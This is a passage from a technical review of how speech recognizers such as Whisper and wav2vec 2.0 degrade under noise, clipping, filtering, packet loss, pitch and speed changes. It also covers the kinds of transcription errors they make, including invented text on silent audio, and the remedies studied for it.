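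Evidence from speech that switches languages suggests that a second language can also damage the transcription of the first. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) tested two models that transcribe individual speech sounds and one that generates speech. When an utterance contained two languages, the models lost 32 to 79% of the sounds found in only one of them, compared with processing each part separately. Sounds common to both were affected much less. Yanuka and colleagues traced the losses to an internal estimate of the language that the models form from the whole input. They found a similar estimate inside Whisper, and editing it changed the language of the transcript.

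In these recordings the languages alternate, so the result doesn't show what happens when they overlap. A controlled test would mix the same English sentences with background speech in English and in another language at the same SNR, preferably from one bilingual speaker. Adding steady noise shaped to each background's spectrum as a comparison would show how much of any difference comes from power alone. Running Whisper once with automatic language detection and once with the language fixed to English would separate wrong-language transcripts from ordinary recognition errors.

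## Clipping, filtering and changes of pitch or speed

Unlike noise, which adds other sounds to speech, distortion changes the speech itself. An overloaded microphone flattens the peaks of the waveform, a phone line removes high frequencies, a bad connection leaves gaps, and playback software changes the speed or pitch. These distortions remove or move different information, and the input stages of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 respond to them differently.

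### Clipping and saturation

A 16-bit audio file stores each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. If someone shouts into a microphone or sets the recording level too high, the wave passes the limit and the equipment writes the limit instead. With a gain $g$ and a limit $c$, hard clipping is

$$y = \max(-c, \min(c,\, g\,x))$$

A sine wave amplified to a peak of $A$ and clipped at a limit of $c$ spends a share $\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(c/A)$ of the time at the limit. If the limit is half the peak, the wave is flat two thirds of the time. Because clipping cuts the positive and negative halves equally, it adds only odd multiples of a pure tone's frequency. In this example, the component at three times the frequency has 23% of the amplitude of the component at the tone's own frequency (13 dB weaker), and the one at five times has 4.5% (27 dB weaker).

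A vowel contains dozens of frequencies, and clipping combines them to produce new ones. Many of the new frequencies fall between the formants, the peaks in the spectrum that distinguish one vowel from another. Weak consonants such as the "f" in "fifteen" often stay below the clipping limit, so clipping leaves them intact, which helps listeners. Psychologists found in the 1940s that people still understood most words when clipping was so severe that the wave had only two values.

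A change of volume alone has far less effect than clipping. wav2vec 2.0's normalization cancels it, and in Whisper's spectrogram a tenfold gain adds a constant 0.5 to every value above the floor. Rescaling cannot undo clipping, because clipping cuts peaks of different heights to the same level. This adds energy between the formants in Whisper's spectrogram. In wav2vec 2.0, the normalized samples of a heavily clipped vowel cluster around two values, which is rare in audiobooks.

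Amplifiers and loudspeakers often saturate gradually instead. A common model is

$$y = c\,\tanh(g\,x/c)$$

With soft clipping, a sample that would have reached half the limit loses about 8% of its height, and one that would have reached twice the limit ends up at 96% of the limit. The added frequencies weaken faster toward higher frequencies than with hard clipping. In exact arithmetic a program could reverse the curve, but in a 16-bit file all samples beyond about six times the limit round to the same number.

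The "gain" test in Speech Robust Bench probably works as a clipping test, though the benchmark doesn't call it that. Shah and colleagues amplified recordings by 10 to 40 times with a torchaudio function that cuts off anything outside the range −1 to 1. A recording with a peak of 0.3 would reach 3 at the lowest setting and 12 at the highest. A sine wave with those peaks would be clipped 78% and 95% of the time, respectively, but speech would be clipped less often because it spends more time near zero. The benchmark's difficulty scores rise from 50.0 to 80.7 across the four levels, which a change of volume alone would be unlikely to cause.

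### Filtering, resampling and lossy coding

A low-pass filter removes the frequencies above a cutoff. Resampling to a lower rate has the same effect, because digital audio can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. A recording converted from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second loses everything above 4,000 Hz, and converting it back does not restore those frequencies.

The table shows the frequencies that survive at each severity in Speech Robust Bench, if the program converts resampled audio back to 16,000 samples per second. It also shows how many of Whisper's 80 frequency bands have their centre above the cutoff and so end up nearly empty. (The benchmark's own list gives the lower cutoffs in kilohertz, but they must be hertz.)

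| Severity | Resampling keeps up to | Bands emptied | Low-pass filter keeps up to | Bands emptied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 Hz | 7 | 4,000 Hz | 18 |
| 2 | 4,000 Hz | 18 | 2,833 Hz | 27 |
| 3 | 2,000 Hz | 36 | 1,666 Hz | 40 |
| 4 | 1,000 Hz | 54 | 500 Hz | 67 |

A low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz removes half of Whisper's frequency range but less than a quarter of its bands, because the bands are narrower at low frequencies. The empty bands drop towards the spectrogram's minimum value. Whisper's web training audio presumably included similarly filtered speech, since old telephone lines carried roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz.

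wav2vec 2.0 has no fixed bands to empty. Its learned filters for high frequencies simply respond less, and normalization hardly changes the rest. If 2% of the power was above the cutoff, the remaining speech becomes 1% larger.

A high-pass filter affects the normalization more because most of the power in speech is at low frequencies. If 80% of the power is below the cutoff, the normalization more than doubles the amplitude of what remains, including any hiss at those frequencies. The benchmark's cutoffs run from 500 to 3,000 Hz, and the highest empties about 55 of Whisper's bands.

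The sounds "f" and "s" differ mainly at high frequencies that phone lines remove, so people spelling a name over the phone say "F as in Foxtrot." Losing these frequencies makes the sounds ambiguous to recognizers too, and it affects some voices more than others. Shah and colleagues found that removing high frequencies or raising the pitch tended to increase error rates for women, while the opposite changes tended to increase them for men.

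Lossy coding, used in MP3 files and internet calls, removes detail that people are unlikely to hear. The encoder splits the sound into short frames and frequency components, then drops the components that louder neighbours mask or stores them less precisely. At low bit rates, it also discards the highest frequencies or replaces them with an approximation.

If the rounding error in a band is 20 dB weaker than the speech, it changes the band's power by about 0.04 dB, which is negligible in Whisper's spectrogram. Some phone codecs change the signal more, rebuilding a sound with a similar spectrum but a different waveform. Whisper's spectrogram discards most of that difference, while wav2vec 2.0 receives the altered samples directly.

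Speech Robust Bench does not test lossy coding. LibriSpeech comes from MP3 files, so the "clean" recordings in most tests already contain some coding damage, as do the audiobook recordings used to train wav2vec 2.0. A coding test on LibriSpeech therefore measures the effect of a second round of compression.

### Dropped packets

Internet calls send speech in packets, often 20 milliseconds long. When a packet arrives too late or not at all, the receiver has a gap of 320 samples, about one position in either recognizer's encoder. If 10% of packets are lost at random, a 300-millisecond word has a 79% chance of losing at least one, but loses only 30 milliseconds on average. Real losses often come in bursts, and a 100-millisecond gap can remove a whole consonant.

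A gap filled with zeros becomes a dark strip in Whisper's spectrogram. For wav2vec 2.0, the gap also lowers the standard deviation used in normalization, so with 20% of the audio missing, the remaining speech becomes about 12% larger in amplitude. wav2vec 2.0 was trained to fill gaps during pre-training, but that training replaced vectors inside the network with a learned mask vector rather than cutting holes in the waveform.

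Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2025), in *A Front-End Adaptation Network for Improving Speech Recognition Performance in Packet Loss*, tested Whisper on English recordings of native Mandarin speakers after setting varying shares of the frames, chosen at random, to zero. Whisper base got worse as soon as any frames were missing, while large-v2 degraded seriously only when more than 20% were. The pattern was the same in several other languages.

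Size may not be the only reason for the difference. Large-v2 was trained with SpecAugment, which blanks out patches of the input, so its training included gaps that Whisper base's did not. Testing the original large model, which was trained without SpecAugment, would help separate the two explanations.

In another test, Dissen and colleagues removed runs of one to ten phonemes (individual speech sounds) from each utterance. Deletions rose steeply with gap length and made up most of the errors. Insertions fell, because Whisper mostly left out the missing words. Listeners in pub noise similarly leave out words they miss, whereas Whisper tended to complete noisy sentences with wrong words. A silent gap may give the decoder less information for guessing a word than a masked word does.

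Calling software usually conceals gaps in the audio by filling them with plausible generated sound. Two concealment programs lowered Whisper base's error rate. But on recordings that reproduced the packet losses of real Microsoft Teams calls, neither improved on Whisper large-v2 without concealment.

Dissen and colleagues got better results with a small network that repairs the spectrogram before it reaches Whisper. They trained it mainly to reduce Whisper's transcription errors, not to make the audio sound better. It cut deletions by about 10 percentage points in the phoneme test. But when more than about four phonemes were missing, it caused more substitutions than Whisper made alone. Some of these were wrong words that fit the context, which may be worse than omissions for details such as house numbers.

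### Changes of speed and pitch

Playing a recording faster by a factor $a$ gives

$$y(t) = x(a\,t)$$

At $a = 1.5$, a three-second sentence lasts two seconds and every frequency is 1.5 times higher, which raises the pitch by about seven semitones. Tempo change, or time-stretching, changes the duration but keeps the pitch. One common method cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and places them closer together or farther apart. Speeding speech up 1.5 times this way discards about a third of the recording, and slowing it down repeats some of it. The burst of a "t" lasts only about 10 milliseconds, so it can be lost or repeated.

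Pitch-shifting software can combine the two operations. It stretches the recording and then plays it faster, so the length stays the same and every frequency changes by the factor

$$r = 2^{s/12}$$

where $s$ is the number of semitones. The shifts in Speech Robust Bench range from a quarter of an octave ($r = 1.19$) to a full octave ($r = 2$) in each direction.

Raising the pitch of a recording by a quarter octave shifts the part of Whisper's spectrogram above 1,000 Hz up by four or five bands. Raising it by a full octave shifts that part up by 18 bands and pushes everything that was above 4,000 Hz out of the recording's range. Lowering the pitch by an octave leaves the top 18 bands empty, as a low-pass filter would.

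People's voices differ in both pitch and formants. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) describes changing both in training recordings to give recognizers more varied examples of women's voices, which are less common in the data. Women's formants are typically 15 to 20% higher than men's, so a voice shifted by a quarter octave resembles another speaker's. An octave shift doubles or halves every formant, which is more than formants differ between adult speakers.

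Faster speech gives the recognizer less audio for each letter. At 15 characters per second, a typical reading pace, wav2vec 2.0 has about 3.3 frames per character. At double speed it has 1.7, and some of those have to be blanks between double letters. The number of audio frames doesn't limit the length of Whisper's text in this way, but its spectrogram also has fewer columns for each sound. A 60-millisecond consonant spans six columns at normal speed and four at 1.5 times that speed.

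A recording longer than 15 seconds exceeds Whisper's 30-second window when slowed to half speed, so the software has to split it to transcribe all of it. If the software cuts off the excess instead, the missing words count as deletions that don't reflect how well Whisper handles slow speech.

#### Fast speech in PAREDA

*PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested speech at 1.5 times its normal speed. In its 3.9 hours of recordings, one Australian, one Indian and one northern Chinese speaker summarize and discuss language-technology papers. The study compared OpenAI's Whisper service, which runs a large Whisper model, with Microsoft's Phi-4 and with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted for word-for-word transcripts.

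| System | Australian speaker, normal → 1.5x | Indian speaker, normal → 1.5x | Chinese speaker, normal → 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper service | 18.2% → 26.0% | 9.6% → 14.8% | 15.0% → 20.8% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% → 20.8% | 9.0% → 16.2% | 8.6% → 23.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 25.6% | 4.1% → 17.1% | 4.4% → 22.2% |

The Whisper service had the highest WER at normal speed, but its WER rose the least when the speech got faster, by 5.2 to 7.8 points compared with 13.0 to 20.5 for CrisperWhisper. Part of CrisperWhisper's lead at normal speed probably comes from the reference transcripts, which Jin and colleagues made by correcting CrisperWhisper drafts by hand. The references may have kept some of its choices. CrisperWhisper also writes down fillers such as "uh", which Whisper often leaves out. These differences in style would raise the Whisper service's WER at both speeds, so they would mostly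 cancel when the normal-speed WER is subtracted from the faster-speed WER.

Jin and colleagues conclude that speaking rate matters more than accent. WER rose in every comparison, which supports the importance of speed. But they tested only one speaker per accent, so differences between accents could be differences between individual speakers.

### Whisper, Conformer and QuartzNet in three languages

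In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) compared several Whisper models with Conformer, which combines transformer layers with convolution, and QuartzNet, a smaller, purely convolutional recognizer. They took English, Italian and German recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read by volunteers, and altered them with white noise, pitch shifts, time-stretching, and recorded office, café and traffic noise. They used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of each WER. Larger models were generally more robust, but changes to timing and spectrum still reduced their accuracy.

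To interpret the results in extreme noise, they calculated how much of the speech was still audible. The usual measure, the glimpse proportion, divides the sound into cells by time and frequency and counts those where the speech is clearly stronger than the noise, often by 3 dB:

$$\mathrm{GP} = \frac{\text{cells where speech exceeds noise by 3 dB}}{\text{all cells}}$$

When noise leaves almost no glimpses of the speech, even a much better recognizer would do poorly. If many glimpses remain and the transcript is still wrong, the recognizer is failing to use information that is in the audio. Counting glimpses doesn't help explain errors on pitch-shifted or time-stretched speech, because no noise covers it. Those errors come from the changed sound or from processing artifacts.

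The main comparison used the models as released, so that special training would not hide differences between designs. A smaller experiment fine-tuned some of the models on English speech to show how much ordinary adaptation shifts these trends.

An earlier study by Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, in *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, published in 2024, used an older version of Common Voice and found these error rates on unaltered recordings:

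| Recognizer | English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 26% | 37% | 30% |
| Whisper medium | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| QuartzNet | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| Conformer, CTC | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Conformer, transducer | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| FastConformer, hybrid | 10% | 6% | 5% |

The Conformer models were trained on Common Voice, and QuartzNet was adapted to each language with the same collection, which gives them an advantage over Whisper on this test.

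In the English tests, the effects differed by perturbation:

- White noise raised WER almost linearly, and fastest for Whisper base. All the models were clearly worse at a noise amplitude of 0.03. If the noise samples were spread evenly between −0.03 and 0.03, that is an SNR of about 15 dB for a recording with a power of 0.01.
- Pitch shifts raised WER by about the same amount whatever their size. The transducer version of Conformer, which predicts text one piece at a time as the audio advances, was the least affected.
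- Time-stretching harmed every model, even at 0.9 or 1.1 times the normal speed, where people understand speech perfectly well. Whisper large-v3 did better with slowed speech and the Conformer transducer with faster speech. The smaller Whisper models often repeated phrases.
- "Reverberation" was a single delayed copy of the speech, so it tested echo. Changing the setting made little difference, and Whisper large-v3 coped best.

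Katkov and colleagues suggest that any pitch shift makes speech unlike the models' training data, and that this alone is enough to make them less accurate. Artifacts from the pitch-shifting software could produce the same pattern, because even a small shift requires the program to take the sound apart and reassemble it. Shifting a recording up and then back down by the same amount would test this. If WER stayed high at the original pitch, the software would be the cause.

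Both studies found that performance held up better in Italian and German than in English, at least for the larger models. Katkov and colleagues think the more regular spelling of Italian and German may explain this. Whisper base doesn't fit that explanation, since it made more errors in Italian than in English or German. Its small size may make it less able to handle languages with less training data.

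### Sound quality and recognition errors

For wav2vec 2.0, the most useful comparison is again Speech Robust Bench. Its audio-processing category covers the gain, resampling and filter tests, and its special effects include the changes of speed, tempo and pitch. The table gives the degradation scores on LibriSpeech, where higher means more added errors. Shah and colleagues label these scores as normalized for difficulty, although some figures under the same label match raw increases elsewhere in their paper, so they are safest for comparing recognizers with each other:

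| Checkpoint | Clean WER | Audio processing | Special effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | +6.9 | +1.6 |
| Whisper medium | 3.9% | +19.1 | +2.1 |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | +63.6 | +14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8% | +16.9 | +12.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 3.0% | +24.7 | +15.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 3.7% | +30.6 | +20.3 |

Audio processing degraded Whisper base more than it degraded any wav2vec 2.0 model, including the base one. It also degraded Whisper medium slightly more than the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint, although special effects degraded Whisper medium only a sixth as much. On TED talks, the order of these two models reversed, with Whisper medium scoring 22.9 and wav2vec 2.0 scoring 27.6.

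Whisper large-v2 and medium differ by 0.5 points on special effects and by 12.2 on audio processing. SpecAugment is also a plausible reason for the larger gap, because it blanks out frequency bands as well as stretches of time, and filters leave bands empty too. The category scores aren't enough to confirm this, because the gap could also come from the clipped recordings.

In an earlier version of Shah and colleagues' paper, self-trained wav2vec 2.0 had a lower difficulty-adjusted error rate than Whisper large-v2 on resampled and slowed recordings, a difference that isn't visible in the results grouped by category. That score included errors on clean speech, where wav2vec 2.0 already had an advantage, so it doesn't show that wav2vec 2.0 lost less accuracy to the distortion.

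The special effects also show how poorly sound quality predicts errors for the strongest models. The benchmark's harshest tremolo drops the volume to silence 20 times a second, and its estimated loss of quality is close to that of dinner-party speech recorded across a room. Yet Whisper large-v2's degradation score was only 1.6 for the special effects as a whole, compared with 48.6 for the dinner-party recordings. Large-v2 was also nearly unaffected by missing packets, although people easily notice when 10 or 20% of a call is missing.

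The score of 1.6 is an average over 11 effects at four severities, so a few harsh conditions could still be very damaging. This may also explain part of the apparent conflict with Katkov and colleagues, who saw WER rise at 0.9 and 1.1 times normal speed. Their Common Voice recordings come from many volunteers' microphones, and the models already made more errors on them than on audiobooks. The two tests may also have used different time-stretching software. The evidence that small speed changes harm Whisper base is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harm the large models on clean recordings.

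The benchmark's difficulty scores are especially misleading for changes of speed. They average the results of two programs, PESQ and DNSMOS. PESQ compares an altered recording with its original moment by moment, and the recordings no longer line up when the speed changes. It gave similarly high distortion scores to speech slowed to 87.5% of its normal speed (85.7) and to half speed (86.2). DNSMOS, which doesn't need the original, gave 17.6 and 66.7. The average makes a barely noticeable slowdown look like a serious distortion, so the benchmark gives less weight to the errors that slowdown causes.

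## How the transcripts go wrong

Recognizers with the same word error rate can produce very different transcripts. wav2vec 2.0 tends to misspell words and drop letters, while Whisper tends to write fluent text that may be wrong, repeat in a loop or be entirely invented. These errors come from how each model turns sound into text.

### Why the two models make different mistakes

Suppose a clatter of dishes covers the "r" in the eleven wav2vec 2.0 frames that spelled "street", and the blank becomes the top symbol for those two frames. The sequence is then

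s s _ t _ _ e _ e e t

which the CTC rule turns into "steet". The mistake stays local because no frame takes the preceding letters as input. Blanks are also the most common symbol in ordinary CTC output, so a frame with too little usable sound tends to become one. As noise increases, letters disappear first and then whole words. A missed word boundary produces "oakstreet", and a false one produces "fif teen".

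wav2vec 2.0 does learn something about words, because its transformer sees the whole utterance. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how strongly a recognizer's errors depend on the predictability of the text. A wav2vec 2.0 model made more use of textual context than an older type of recognizer, even though it had no explicit language model.

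*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) examines sounds that change because of neighboring sounds, as when "green park" is pronounced "greem park". wav2vec 2.0 often recovered the intended sound, especially when the altered form was not a real word. When it was a real word, the model mostly kept the sound as spoken, even if the rest of the sentence favored the intended word. The model is therefore only weakly biased toward real words.

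Whisper predicts each token partly from the text it has already produced, so one mistake can lead to more. Suppose a recording contains only a humming fridge, and Whisper gives "Thank" a probability of 0.30 as the first token and the end marker 0.25. Greedy decoding picks "Thank". After that, "you" might have a probability of 0.95, the full stop 0.90 and the end marker 0.95. The transcript is then "Thank you.", and every token after the first has a high probability even though the first choice was nearly a tie.

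Loops arise in a similar way. Once the output contains "City of New York City of New York", another "City" is the most likely next word, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. OpenAI's code limits the output for each 30-second window to 224 tokens by default, but that is still enough to push the WER on a six-word sentence above 2,000%.

Whisper can also replace a phrase with a more likely one that sounds similar. *MondegreensEval* isolates this error with 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same but differ in meaning, and compares five Whisper checkpoints with a wav2vec 2.0 model.

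### Five transcripts with the same word error rate

Each of these transcripts of "send it to fifteen oak street" has two word errors, so the WER is always 33.3%.

| Transcript | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send it to fiftean oak stret | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.9% |
| send it to fifteen oakstreet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.4% |
| send it to fifty oak trees | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17.2% |
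| send it to street | 0 | 2 | 0 | 41.4% |
| send it to fifteen oak street thank you | 0 | 0 | 2 | 34.5% |

The first two are typical of wav2vec 2.0, and the third and fifth of Whisper. Either model could produce the fourth. The CER helps separate the cases, since it is far below the WER for misspellings and about as high or higher for missing and invented words. The split into substitutions, deletions and insertions helps too, but it counts both "fiftean" and "fifty" as substitutions.

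A few loops can also dominate a model's average error rate. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested three OpenAI checkpoints and two versions of Whisper adapted to Malay. One of the adapted versions had a WER of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips that contained loops. For 1% of clips to add 27 points, their WER must average about 2,700%. Anyone choosing a recognizer would want to know whether it is poor on everything or good on 99% of clips and useless on the rest.

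Invented text may contain no insertions. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 20 recognizers, gives the example of "ripped ocean jumper", which Whisper large-v3 transcribed as "Thank you." That is two substitutions and a deletion, a WER of 100%. Whisper small transcribed "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", a WER of 75%. The scores are fairly close, but the second transcript clearly comes from the audio and the first does not.

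*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) makes the same distinction, defining hallucinations as fluent, coherent output with no connection to the input. Atwany and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to find them by comparing each transcript with the correct text. They report the share of recordings with a hallucination separately from WER. Added noise, pitch shifts and time-stretching all raised that share. Serious hallucinations sometimes occurred even when WER was low, and there were sometimes few hallucinations when it was high.

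*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) scores errors of wording, sound, grammar and meaning separately. Word error rate does not distinguish between these under degraded conditions, where perturbation tests use it most.

### Words with a missing sound

When noise replaces a speech sound, people often hear the word as complete. This effect, called phonemic restoration, disappears if the gap is silent. In *Under the hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026) tested how the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint and Whisper large-v3 respond to the same manipulation.

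The researchers used 60 English words, such as "taxonomy", and 60 invented words with similar endings, such as "nastonomy". In each word, they took an "m", "n", "r" or "l" at the start of the last syllable and covered it with noise of equal power, replaced it with that noise, or replaced it with silence. They used two lengths of silence, a longer one that removed most traces of the sound from its neighbours and a shorter one that left those traces in place.

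Small classifiers then predicted from each encoder layer where in the mouth the sound is made, how it is made, and whether the vocal cords vibrate. The table counts the cases, out of 60, in which all three predictions were right, using the layer where each model's classifiers did best.

| Change to the sound | wav2vec 2.0, real words | wav2vec 2.0, invented words | Whisper, real words | Whisper, invented words |
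|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Noise added | 51 | 42 | 54 | 55 |
| Narrow silent gap | 53 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
| Wide silent gap | 37 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Replaced by noise | 21 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Replacing the sound with noise impaired both models most, the reverse of the human pattern. When the classifiers made errors in that condition, they mostly identified a fricative, a hissing sound such as "f", which accounted for 74% of the errors for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper. The networks apparently encode the noise as a speech sound instead of as something covering one.

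wav2vec 2.0 recovered more of the missing sounds, and it did better in real words than in invented ones, which again suggests that it has learned something about vocabulary. But part of the recovery may be a default guess. All five of the sounds recovered from Whisper's real words in the last row were "n", the most common consonant in conversational English. Gessinger and colleagues suggest that its frequency may have biased the recognizers or the classifiers.

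The study does not show which model transcribes "taxonomy" correctly, because the researchers left transcripts for future work. Whisper's decoder comes after the layers they tested and could still supply the right word. wav2vec 2.0's advantage may also depend on the kind of omission. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) examines final consonants that speakers of African American English drop naturally. Similar classifiers in that study peaked at about 93 to 95% accuracy with wav2vec 2.0 base and 94 to 96% with Whisper small.

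### Invented sentences in 2023

The best-known evidence of invented text comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers searched for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than the actual speech, then checked these by hand.

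The transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, were confirmed to contain invented text. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. In one recording, a person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and one of the transcripts added text about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% of the invented passages as harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and false names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. Another 8% contained phrases from online video, such as "Thank you for watching!", or made-up web addresses.

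Invented text appeared in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings from other speakers. On average, speakers with aphasia were not speaking for 41% of the recording time, compared with 15% for the other speakers. The higher rate of invented text is consistent with the mechanism in the fridge example, since the decoder has little sound to constrain its text during pauses.

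By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Random variation can't explain that drop, since 312 of the 374 transcripts from the spring runs contained invented text. OpenAI had updated Whisper in November.

Recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text on the same 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favored the competitors, because the set included only recordings on which Whisper had failed. Newer systems also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise.

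### Newer checkpoints and sound without speech

Later studies mostly use recordings with no speech, where any text is invented and nobody has to judge borderline cases. WER is undefined for these recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers instead report the percentage of files for which the recognizer produces text.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence. It wrote words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these false transcripts and "thanks for watching" another tenth, which suggests they come from video captions in the training data. In a smaller test, they cut or joined 200 sounds to make clips of fixed lengths. Whisper wrote words for 52.1% of the 1-second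 clips, 11.6% of the 10-second clips and 62.3% of the 30-second clips.

Zolkepli's figures from September 2026 are higher:

| Sound | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room tone (42 clips) | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music (600 clips) | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other non-speech sounds (1,168 clips) | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

The rates in the table count only output that contains words. If a lone full stop also counted, every rate would be 100%, so rates from different studies are hard to compare without knowing what each study counted.

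Decoding settings matter too. Zolkepli's last row uses FSD50K, a public collection of sound effects, without temperature fallback, one of Whisper's safeguards. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) ran large-v3 on a larger selection from FSD50K with Whisper's no-speech filter on, and it wrote text for 21.35% of the files. They list the same figure for Whisper small, so one of the two may be a copying error. On two other collections, large-v3 wrote text for 44.25% and 76.08% of files even with the filter. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report 86.88% for large-v3 and 72.63% for Whisper small.

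These rates don't apply to ordinary speech. Zolkepli also searched existing collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a separate program detected no speech. This happened on 54.70% of clips in AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sound, 2.94% in meeting recordings and 0.01% in carefully selected read speech. Most speech collections cut their clips tightly around the speech, which removes the stretches without speech that trigger the problem. A perturbation test built on LibriSpeech, which is cut this way, will probably show little invented text unless the perturbation drowns out the speech.

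### Remedies and their costs

A **voice-activity detector** is a small separate program that passes only the stretches with speech to Whisper. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and placed everyday sounds before or after the speech, which raised WER to 104.8%. A detector called Silero brought it down to 8.0%, and an older one, WebRTC, only to 68.3%. With Silero, detectable invented text remained in just 0.2% of files, so most of the remaining errors probably come from speech that the detector cut off. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that the detector in WhisperX, a program built around Whisper, discarded none of the LibriSpeech utterances. But LibriSpeech is clean, and a detector is much more likely to miss words in loud noise.

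**Decoding thresholds.** For each window, Whisper estimates the probability that it contains no speech. OpenAI's code discards the text if this exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1. In the fridge example, that average is

$$\frac{\ln 0.30 + \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.90 + \ln 0.95}{4} \approx -0.35$$

so "Thank you." would survive even if the no-speech probability were 0.9. The filter catches hesitant inventions but misses confident ones.

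Lowering the no-speech threshold catches more inventions and rejects more real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured the trade-off for Whisper medium:

| No-speech threshold | Non-speech files with text | WER on LibriSpeech | Speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.75% | 5.46% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.49% | 5.48% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 20.42% | 5.54% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.08% | 5.77% | 0.80% |

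For Whisper medium on clean speech, a threshold of 0.4 seems to be a good tradeoff. For large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 only reduced the average rate from 47.2% to 46.0%. The paper's own method, which removes part of the decoder's internal signal when Whisper detects probable silence, reduced large-v3's rate to 4.09%. But it also raised WER on clean LibriSpeech from 4.06% to 6.17% and dropped 2.86% of the utterances.

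**Temperature fallback.** Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Whisper starts at 0, where it always takes the most probable token. If the average log-probability is too low, or the text compresses so well that it is probably a loop, the software decodes the window again at a higher temperature, up to 1.0. This can break a loop, but it takes more time and makes the new text partly random. The fallback may also explain why Koenecke and colleagues got different invented text from the same recording with the temperature set to 0, since OpenAI's service treats 0 as a starting point.

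Software can delete phrases that Whisper often invents. In a test by Barański and colleagues, deleting repetition loops and listed phrases reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%, or to 6.5% when combined with the Silero speech detector. Their list leaves out "thank you", the most common invention, because people also say it in real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from only 1,200 clips, and it barely helped on new sounds.

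**Retraining.** Engineers can train Whisper further on non-speech sound paired with empty transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that this cut invented text on non-speech audio by over 80% without reducing accuracy on speech. The training can also make a model miss real speech. Zolkepli's Malay version, trained partly on such sound, wrote words for only 16.7% of room-tone clips but recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli then added computer-voiced recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, to teach the model to transcribe them when spoken. The best resulting version wrote words for 2.4% of room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

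Studies differ in which of these protections they leave on. Barański and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0 and Zolkepli switched fallback off, so neither measured how much fallback helps. Atwany and colleagues used each model's default settings, but defaults depend on the software. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, lacks the no-speech threshold and the log-probability and compression checks. The same Whisper checkpoint could therefore loop or invent text more often in a product that runs on vLLM than in a test that uses OpenAI's own code.

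## Why some models hold up better: size, training data and language

Whisper's larger checkpoints lose less accuracy than wav2vec 2.0 in most perturbation tests. Their design may be one reason, but they also have more parameters, and OpenAI trained them on far more transcribed speech, from more kinds of recordings and in more languages. Comparing two released checkpoints doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

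### The fine-tuning confound

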